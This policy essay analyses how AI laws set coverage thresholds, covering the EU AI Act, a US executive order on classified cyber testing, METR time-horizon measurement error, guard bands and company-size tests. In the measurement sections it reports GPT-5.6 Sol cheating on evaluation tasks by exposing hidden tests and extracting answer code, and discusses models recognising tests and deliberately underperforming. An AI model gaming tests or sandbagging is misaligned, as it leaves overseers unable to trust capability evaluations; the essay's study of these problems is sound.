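The EU's AI Act puts its heavier duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities matching or exceeding those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

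Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. Some concern how the developer built the model, including its number of parameters, training data and training compute. Others concern what the model can do, such as its benchmark results, how well it learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The rest concern its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, but it sets no threshold for any of the capabilities.

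The Commission could use this power to deal with a distilled model that has frontier abilities but took little compute to train. It would have to find the model first, since a developer below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission. The criteria also describe general ability and don't single out dangerous skills, so a model that excels at translation and mathematics could meet them more easily than a mediocre one that is very good at hacking.

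The Commission has to tell a developer why it was designated, and after six months the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider based on new facts.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States chose a narrower, classified capability test. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order mentions no other kind of danger in connection with the test or threshold, so a model dangerous only in biology would apparently not be covered.

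Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, this phrase refers to the threshold. Developers then ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it, but the order doesn't name an official to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as having the director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, several agencies build the process that determines the threshold, and the director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses it. The director probably does judge individual models in practice, as both commentaries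 expect, but the order doesn't state this.

Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to choose those partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or create rights enforceable in court.

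Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can decline to share their models but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. However, the order doesn't let the agency demand an unreleased model, so if a developer refuses to share one, the NSA may have to wait and test the public version. A warning would be much less useful by then.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework. It had not released the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

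### Published and secret cut-offs

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A good hacking test may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train a model on published questions, or teach it to fail them without reducing its hacking ability. The government would then be measuring how well developers had prepared for the test rather than how well the model can hack.

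This argument doesn't apply to the cut-off itself. Suppose the NSA announced that a model is covered if it solves 30 of 50 unseen tasks of a described type. A developer could write similar tasks and estimate where its model stood, but it couldn't train on the real ones. It might make the model worse at hacking in general to stay below 30, which would reduce the danger the government cares about. It could still release a model that solves 29 tasks and is practically as dangerous as one that solves 30, but any cut-off has that problem. A foreign intelligence service might also learn from the published figure roughly what worries the NSA, which would do some harm, though probably little compared with revealing the tasks.

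The main advantage of a numeric cut-off is that companies can tell in advance whether the law covers them, and keeping the number secret removes that advantage. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model. She points to export controls, where the government has long published limits such as the length of encryption keys while keeping its own assessment methods classified. AI regulators could likewise publish a compute or capability screen and keep the detailed tests secret.

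The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a hacking score, unlike the number of bits in a key, depends on the tasks and on how hard the tester tries. But publishing the kinds of tasks, the rules for running them and the passing score would give developers much more notice than they have now. The US standards agency NIST may offer a template. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data the agency supplies exclusively for that purpose.

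Secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes. A developer that doesn't know the test or the cut-off can't show that the NSA ran the test badly or misread the result. De Mooy wants the government to give written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and to allow an appeal to a different authority. She also wants the model to be released after the review unless the government identifies a legal power to restrict it.

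Even a voluntary process should include an appeal, because companies may not feel free to refuse to take part. De Mooy notes that while the framework was under development, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in remarks reproduced by Tom's Hardware that the government's role in deciding who gets early access could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. An official with a secret cut-off could also move it to catch a disfavoured company, and nobody outside would know.

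The Federation of American Scientists proposes using independent assessors with security clearances. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already work with the agencies and don't depend on AI developers for money. The centres could check the tests and results without making them public, and the government would still make the final decision. This would catch technical errors better than the present arrangement, under which the NSA in effect checks its own work. But a company still couldn't find out what the threshold was until its model had crossed it.

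## Measurement error in capability scores

A legislature could avoid the secrecy of the American cyber threshold by writing a published test score into law. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which the non-profit METR calculates for leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model had cheated. A law that required safeguards for every model with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours would exempt the model under the first estimate and cover it under the other two.

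### From working hours to a score

METR's suite in the first half of 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to do the task as fast as they could and took the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, it counts as a 4-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The model being tested then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

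Models generally do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. For a model with that curve, a 16-hour cut-off at 50% success is the same as a 95-minute cut-off at 80%. A statute that omitted the success rate would therefore leave the threshold undefined.

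Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success threshold does not measure reliable performance. This is a good reason not to replace an engineer with the model. The objection matters less for misuse, because a 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can try again.

The curve is also very flat. By the formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes about 46% of 16-hour tasks, while a model at the cut-off completes 50%. A tester would need roughly a thousand 16-hour tasks to tell the two models apart reliably if those tasks were the only evidence. METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its suite.

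### Errors in the tasks and in the curve

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon, which it calculates by redrawing the tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

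Most of this noise comes from the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one old GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. A three-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 in December but covered it in February.

The interval leaves out uncertainty about the human times. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) calculates that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 16 hours might take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The longest listed times are probably too high, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to be listed among the longest. Correcting for this could lower the leading models'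 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR considers anything from no change to a 60% reduction possible.

Measured horizons also depend on who is timed. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. If those people took twice as long as the professionals a legislature had in mind, every horizon would be twice as long as it would be with those professionals, and the 16-hour law would apply at 8 hours of their time.

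In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The procedure had penalised steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too flat and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%, so it could have lowered a model's horizon from 18 hours to 14.4 hours after its developer had already paid for the safeguards.

Better performance can even lower a model's score. When METR's analyst altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and a curve flat enough to fit those failures also predicts a fair amount of success on very long tasks. A developer whose model scored just above a legal threshold could therefore escape the law by fixing some trivial errors.

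By then the suite was running out of hard tasks, a problem called saturation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". METR could estimate Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The imagined law's cut-off would be at the point where the test stops giving reliable measurements.

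METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is far longer than 16 hours, so the law would now cover these models by a fairly wide margin. But most human completion times in the new suite are estimates, and a legislature that responded by raising the threshold to 40 hours would face the old problem again.

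### Whether cheating counts

METR usually marks cheating as failure. METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Marking these attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Leaving them out removed all the data for several informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Marking them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

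How to score a model that steals the answer to a research problem depends on the purpose of the law. A law about automated research should count the theft as a failure, because the model did no research, while a law about hacking should arguably count it as evidence of the ability the law is meant to control.

METR still judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. An official required to decide by the time horizon alone could not have used that evidence.

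### A 16-hour line with a margin

How likely is it that GPT-5.6 Sol was really above 16 hours, if we accept METR's usual treatment of cheating? A rough answer assumes that the error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the true horizon follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of 11.3. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is

(ln 40 − ln 5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.53

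The cut-off is ln 16 − ln 11.3 ≈ 0.35 above the centre, or 0.66 standard deviations. The chance of a value above the cut-off is about 26%.

This treats the confidence interval as the range where the true value probably lies, which is convenient but not strictly what a confidence interval means. The interval is also lopsided, even on a logarithmic scale. Centring the curve on the middle of the interval, at about 14 hours, would raise the chance to 41%. Using the 71-hour estimate and its interval would raise it to about 81%, so the rule on cheating affects the result more than the statistical details do.

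A guard band is a margin between the capability level that matters and the cut-off used in testing. If the level that matters is a time horizon of 16 hours, the regulator might impose duties at a measured horizon of 12 or 8 hours. The table shows how a guard band affects two hypothetical models, assuming the same measurement error. One has a true horizon of 24 hours and should be covered, while the other has one of 8 hours and should not.

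| Cut-off used in testing | Chance of missing the 24-hour model | Chance of a false alarm for the 8-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 22% | 10% |
| 12 hours | 10% | 22% |
| 8 hours | 2% | 50% |
| 5.7 hours | 0.3% | 74% |

The regulator can set the width using the cost-loss rule from earlier. If missing a dangerous model is three times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the chance that a model is above the line reaches one in four. That puts the testing cut-off at 11.2 hours, which would just catch GPT-5.6 Sol. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 8 hours.

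A wide guard band burdens the leading developers less than the false-alarm column suggests. Horizons double about every four months, so halving the cut-off makes their duties begin about four months earlier. But a small company whose model stays at 8 hours has to meet those duties for as long as it offers the model.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its AI research threshold, which its models reach when they double the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Because the estimate is about equal to the threshold, the chance that the true figure is above it is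 about even.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The wording leaves some room for doubt. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and counting only that share of the extra progress gives a factor of 1.8. A guard band at 1.5 would have avoided the argument, since the estimate published with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier was already at least 1.5.

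### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval shows how much a score would vary if testers repeated the same procedure with a different draw of tasks, but not whether the procedure was sound.

A model's score depends partly on the **harness**, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes its actions to the test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using the standard harness from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. It scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, which is sensible for ranking them. But a regulator worried about misuse needs the higher score, because attackers will use the best harness they can get.

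The difference is sometimes smaller. METR ran five models on the same tasks using its old and new testing software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes. The intervals were wide enough to include both changes.

**Faulty questions** can make a high cut-off unreachable. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. It reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole test, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote a correct solution every time might therefore score only 84%, and one that scored 95% might have seen the expected answers in training. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a revision of FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians, that addressed errors in 42% of the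 problems.

Even well-designed tasks can give misleading scores if developers know roughly what they are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's early suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and their topics were public, so a company could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, to just over seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of task.

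Testers can also fail to bring out an ability the model has, which evaluators call **weak elicitation**. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a test of long professional tasks in which Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), the firm thinks safety filters held both models back. GPT-6 Astra came first when the three fields in which the filters intervened were excluded. Two of those fields were cybersecurity and biology, where a regulator would most want to know what a model can do once somebody gets past the filters.

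The hardest error to correct arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't say how often. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a test, recognises half of those as tests and deliberately fails a third of the ones it recognises. It will score 50%, so a law with a 55% cut-off won't apply to it. Repeating the test a thousand times would reduce random error but leave the score near 50%.

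METR worries that models may learn to evade detection, so a future model with fewer visible faults could be more alarming than GPT-5.6 Sol. It says a traditional test before release can't settle whether a model is doing this, because evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A wider guard band helps against random error but offers little protection against concealment, since nobody knows how much ability the model is hiding.

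### What better measurement would cost

Using several measures can reveal when a score reflects the quirks of one test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete research tasks inside the company. In October they succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's new suite is about a working week. OpenAI would therefore be well above the 16-hour law's threshold by METR's measure, but far below it by its own.

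In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He calculates horizons of about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the latter for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from the definition of human time. METR's testers have no background in a task, whereas an expert who knows the project may finish it much faster, so a task that METR lists as two hours might be 20 minutes in a company's records. But real work is also messier than an automatically scored test. A legislature worried about automated research should probably give more weight to the workplace data, though it would then depend on figures that the regulated company compiles itself.

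METR has also proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5, which has a time horizon of three and a half hours, made no real progress, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. This measure doesn't need a pass mark, but METR had to estimate the cost of the human work from two interviews and a language model's guesses.

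Outside testers would help if they were independent. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person organisation that is funded mainly by philanthropy and gets free computing credits from the big AI companies. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of them. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks, and Anthropic could edit the summary. The 11-week investigation was much more thorough, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. A statute could give testers the right to enter companies and publish their findings, at some risk to trade secrets, but it couldn't as easily provide the testers.

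Regulators can also require a **protocol fixed in advance** that specifies the harness, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating. If METR's standard rule had been fixed beforehand, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had one official score of 11.3 hours, but that score would still have been a poor measurement. A fixed protocol also prevents needed improvements, such as replacing a broken task or choosing a harness that suits a new model. The best compromise may be to allow such changes but require the tester to publish the score with and without them.

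Reporting an interval is free once the testing is done, but narrowing it is expensive. When METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Timing three people on each of 100 week-long tasks, at $150 an hour, would cost $1.8 million, and developers might make the suite obsolete within a few months.

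The most cautious rule would impose the duty whenever the upper end of the interval is above the cut-off. With the error assumed earlier, this is the same as a testing cut-off of 5.7 hours, the last row of the table. The rule also gives developers a reason to cooperate, because better measurement can free them from the duty. On METR's old suite, Opus 4.5 had an upper end of about 21 hours, so the 16-hour law would have covered it. On the enlarged suite, its estimate rose from 289 to 320 minutes, but the upper end fell to about 12 hours, so the model would have been exempt.

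Relying on the upper end of the interval works badly when the test is saturated. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol without the cheating attempts ends at 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work and would have triggered almost any duty a legislature might tie to the score. The developer couldn't have narrowed the interval by giving METR more access, because the suite had too few long tasks. Someone would first have to write more of them and pay people to do them. A law that relies on the upper end should specify who does that and what happens to the model in the meantime.

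## Company size, combined tests and firms' responses

Some laws set tests for the developer as well as the model, partly because an accountant can measure a company's revenue far more accurately than METR can measure a model's time horizon. Revenue also roughly indicates what a company can afford, and some duties, such as protecting whistleblowers or preventing theft, concern the whole company rather than a single model.

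SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The heavier duties, including a published safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to these large developers. A smaller company may therefore face little or no penalty for failing to report an incident.

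An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among several changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million threshold was thus a result of political bargaining, and it exempted a developer earning $300 million from the heavier duties even though the developer's risk had not changed.

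Counting affiliates stops a large company from escaping the law by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. Using the previous year's revenue gives companies notice, but a fast-growing company's duties can lag behind its size. A developer whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 has only the lighter duties until January 2028.

Companies usually spend heavily on research before they earn much revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. A revenue test would miss such a company, but a spending test would cover it once its research budget was large enough. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 uses both tests. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or whose yearly AI research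 budget exceeded $1 billion.

The EU's AI Act instead sets a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is only one of the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, so reaching it doesn't automatically bring extra duties. The number of users gives some indication of how many people a faulty model could affect, which neither revenue nor compute does directly. But anyone can run a downloadable model without registering, so a very popular one might have few registered users or none.

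### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for starting with the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025. They argue that lawmakers should aim frontier rules at the few large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, and they suggest annual spending on AI research as a possible trigger. (Ball now works at OpenAI, which any such rule would cover.)

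Their argument rests partly on where the danger arises. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a thief who gets into its systems may take several models at once. A law that applies only to particular models has to specify when an updated model counts as a new one and whether an unreleased experiment counts at all, while one that applies to the company can require it to manage the risks from everything it builds. Banking supervisors likewise examine a whole bank and not just its individual loans.

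A company-level trigger should also last longer. If developers switch from large pre-training runs to reinforcement learning or heavy inference, a threshold for training compute may miss their best models, but they will probably still spend billions of dollars on research. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model can also tell immediately that it spends far less than that.

A test based on company size can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. The firm might distil a model from a larger one, as DeepSeek did with R1, or remove the safeguards from a model that someone else has published. Revenue is a particularly poor guide because a company may earn nothing from a dangerous model it gives away.

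Exempting small firms still makes sense for duties whose main cost is paperwork. If a safety framework costs $2 million to write and maintain, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 40% for one earning $5 million. But if a small firm's model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million regardless of the firm's size. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter the firm much, since it couldn't pay the damages. A government that wants to spare small firms the expense could pay for their testing instead of exempting them from it.

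Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore convincing for rules on internal governance and security at the leading laboratories, but much weaker as a reason to ignore everyone else. Lawmakers can use a company test for some duties and a model test for others.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

A law that joins two tests with "and" covers only developers that meet both, so it can't cover more of them than either test would alone. Joining the tests with "or" covers developers that meet either one. The table applies three rules to four invented developers:

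- Rule 1 requires training compute above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties.
- Rule 2 requires either of these.
- Rule 3 requires training compute above 10^26 FLOP and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion. It has the same structure as Anthropic's framework, with the compute figure borrowed from SB 53 for comparison.

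| Developer | Largest model | Revenue | AI research spending | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion, all from AI | $10 billion | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 million, all from AI | $1.5 billion | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Small firm with a distilled model that helps with pathogens | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million, all from AI | $20 million | Missed | Missed | Missed |
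| Supermarket chain with a shopping assistant | 10^23 FLOP | $50 billion, almost none from AI | $50 million | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Rule 2 covers the supermarket because the rule counts all revenue. Thousands of companies earn more than $500 million a year, so a law that joined the tests this way would mostly regulate firms that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Counting only revenue from AI would fix this, but the supermarket would then have to work out how much of its grocery sales came from the assistant. SB 53 can use gross revenue without covering such firms because its compute test already excludes them.

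Rule 3 gives the most sensible results of the three, but it still misses the small firm. Only a test of what the model can do would catch that firm, and a drafter would have to add the test with "or", because "and" would make the law even narrower.

A rule that applies only to companies meeting both tests misses more dangerous developers, while a rule that applies to companies meeting either test covers more harmless ones. Suppose there are 10 dangerous developers and 500 harmless ones, and each test catches 80% of the dangerous developers and 10% of the harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent, the "both" rule covers an average of 6.4 dangerous developers and 5 harmless ones, and the "either" rule covers 9.6 and 95. The "either" rule is clearly better for a duty that costs little. But if the duty costs each company $50 million, covering the extra 90 harmless developers would add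 $4.5 billion. In practice the difference between the two rules would be smaller, because companies with large revenues also tend to use a lot of compute, so the tests' errors aren't independent.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has a longer list of scale tests:

- a valuation above $10 billion, where AI makes up a substantial part of the business
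- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in AI revenue
- training compute above 10^26 FLOP, or a figure that a new state commission would set
- more than 500 staff working on AI worldwide

A company would also need systems with frontier capabilities and, according to a summary by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), must do substantial AI research in California. The effect of such a list depends on how many of the scale tests a company must meet. A drafter can require any one of the six (joining them with "or"), all six (joining them with "and"), or a number in between. The well-funded start-up in the table would meet at least the compute and research spending tests, so a rule requiring any two would cover it, while a rule requiring all six would not.

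### Correcting the number in Europe

These combined tests can still misclassify a particular model, so the EU's AI Act allows corrections in both directions. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate individual models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

To rebut the presumption, a developer has to submit well-supported arguments with its notification that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" doesn't pose systemic risk. Suppose a developer uses an outdated method to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model performs no better than ones trained with a twentieth as much compute. The developer could submit test results showing that the model is far behind the most advanced ones. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient,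 it rejects them and the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

Designation works the other way, and could bring in a distilled model that matches the leading models on little compute. This is a practical way to use qualitative judgement because the experts on the scientific panel that alerts the Commission only have to explain why the threshold is wrong for one model, without turning their concern into a general number.

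The design will probably correct over-inclusion better than under-inclusion, although missing a dangerous model is usually the worse mistake. A developer whose model is wrongly included knows the model well and saves money by proving its case. If a model is wrongly left out, its developer has no reason to tell anyone, so the Commission or the panel has to discover the model, test it and defend the decision to include it. The Commission could reduce this imbalance by routinely testing popular models below the threshold.

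It is too early to judge the system by its results. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there has been little time for contested cases to accumulate. Successful rebuttals may also be hard for outsiders to see. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be that a model people expected to see is missing from the list.

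California has no equivalent for individual models. A developer above SB 53's thresholds is still bound by the law's duties even if it shows that its model is harmless, and no official can extend those duties to a dangerous model below the thresholds. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. This protects companies from possible abuse of the power, but recommending a change to the legislature is a slow way to deal with one dangerous model.

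### Capping the share of compute that goes to AI research

California's proposals of November 2026, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would measure how a company divides its computing power. Wiblin, who supports the plan, says that companies would report this division every quarter and that the state could cap the share used by AI systems doing AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable.

The state would first have to define the share it wants to cap. A cap on a share doesn't limit the total. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 66% of them for research that makes its models more capable, and the state caps that share at 20%. The company can now use 20,000 chips for this research instead of 66,000. If it triples its fleet over the next year, it can use 60,000 and stay within the cap. (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses these two percentages in an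 example where a company devotes 51% of its compute to customers once it slows down.) An absolute limit wouldn't loosen as the company grew, but it would restrict a large company much more severely than a small one.

Chips also differ in speed, so a company can't just add up the hours they run. If a new chip does four times as much work per hour as an old one, 1,000 hours on the new chip should count as 4,000 on the old. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job, with the type of chip, the hours used, the user and the purpose, and weight the hours by chip speed before publishing totals. The law would also have to cover rented chips and specify whether the cap applies at every moment or to an average over the quarter.

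Defining AI research is harder. Wiblin wants a definition that companies can't get around by relabelling their work. Dean and Larsen separate research on capabilities from other research, but the same experiment can belong to both. A company might train a model to find errors in code to make its products safer, then discover that the model also speeds up development of its successor. California's cap also has to separate research by AI systems from research by people using them as tools, and the law would need a rule for counting jobs that mix the two.

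The state also needs a reason for choosing one percentage over another. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the policy group IFP, proposes first identifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, then setting thresholds through careful analysis. Companies that exceeded a threshold would then have an incentive to shift resources elsewhere, for example to serving customers. Hardly any data currently exists for such an analysis. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds no systematic reporting on how much compute the leading laboratories give to AI-directed experiments. It would make sense to require disclosure first and set the cap after several quarters of reports.

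Supporters of the cap worry that there isn't time for this. Wiblin thinks AI systems could start doing nearly all the work of developing their successors as early as summer 2027, while a law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. However, the cap may be dropped before then. When the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap.

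### Staying just below the line

Companies try to influence which side of a threshold they fall on. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. For example, it must then draw up a formal plan before large layoffs, and until the 2017 reforms it also had to set up a works council. In 2012 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Economists call this kind of clustering bunching.

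Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used it to estimate what the laws cost. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), they compared the actual sizes of French firms from 1995 to 2007 with the sizes their economic model predicted without the laws. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fall easily, and 1.3% if they could. The larger figure therefore depends heavily on how the French labour market works and does not apply to AI.

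Some of the French bunching may reflect firms under-reporting their staff. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022 after finding much less bunching at 49 in payroll records than in the firms' own tax declarations. The distinction is important for AI too, because a developer that trains a slightly smaller model has changed its behaviour a little, while one that merely reports a smaller total has broken the law. The regulator can't tell the two apart without checking the developer's records.

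A company has a financial reason to stay below a revenue threshold only if doing so sacrifices less profit than the duties above it would cost. Suppose those duties apply above $500 million in revenue and cost $10 million a year, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Forgoing $50 million of revenue would lose it $10 million of profit, so only companies that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $550 million have a reason to hold back. Few would, since growing companies pass through that range quickly.

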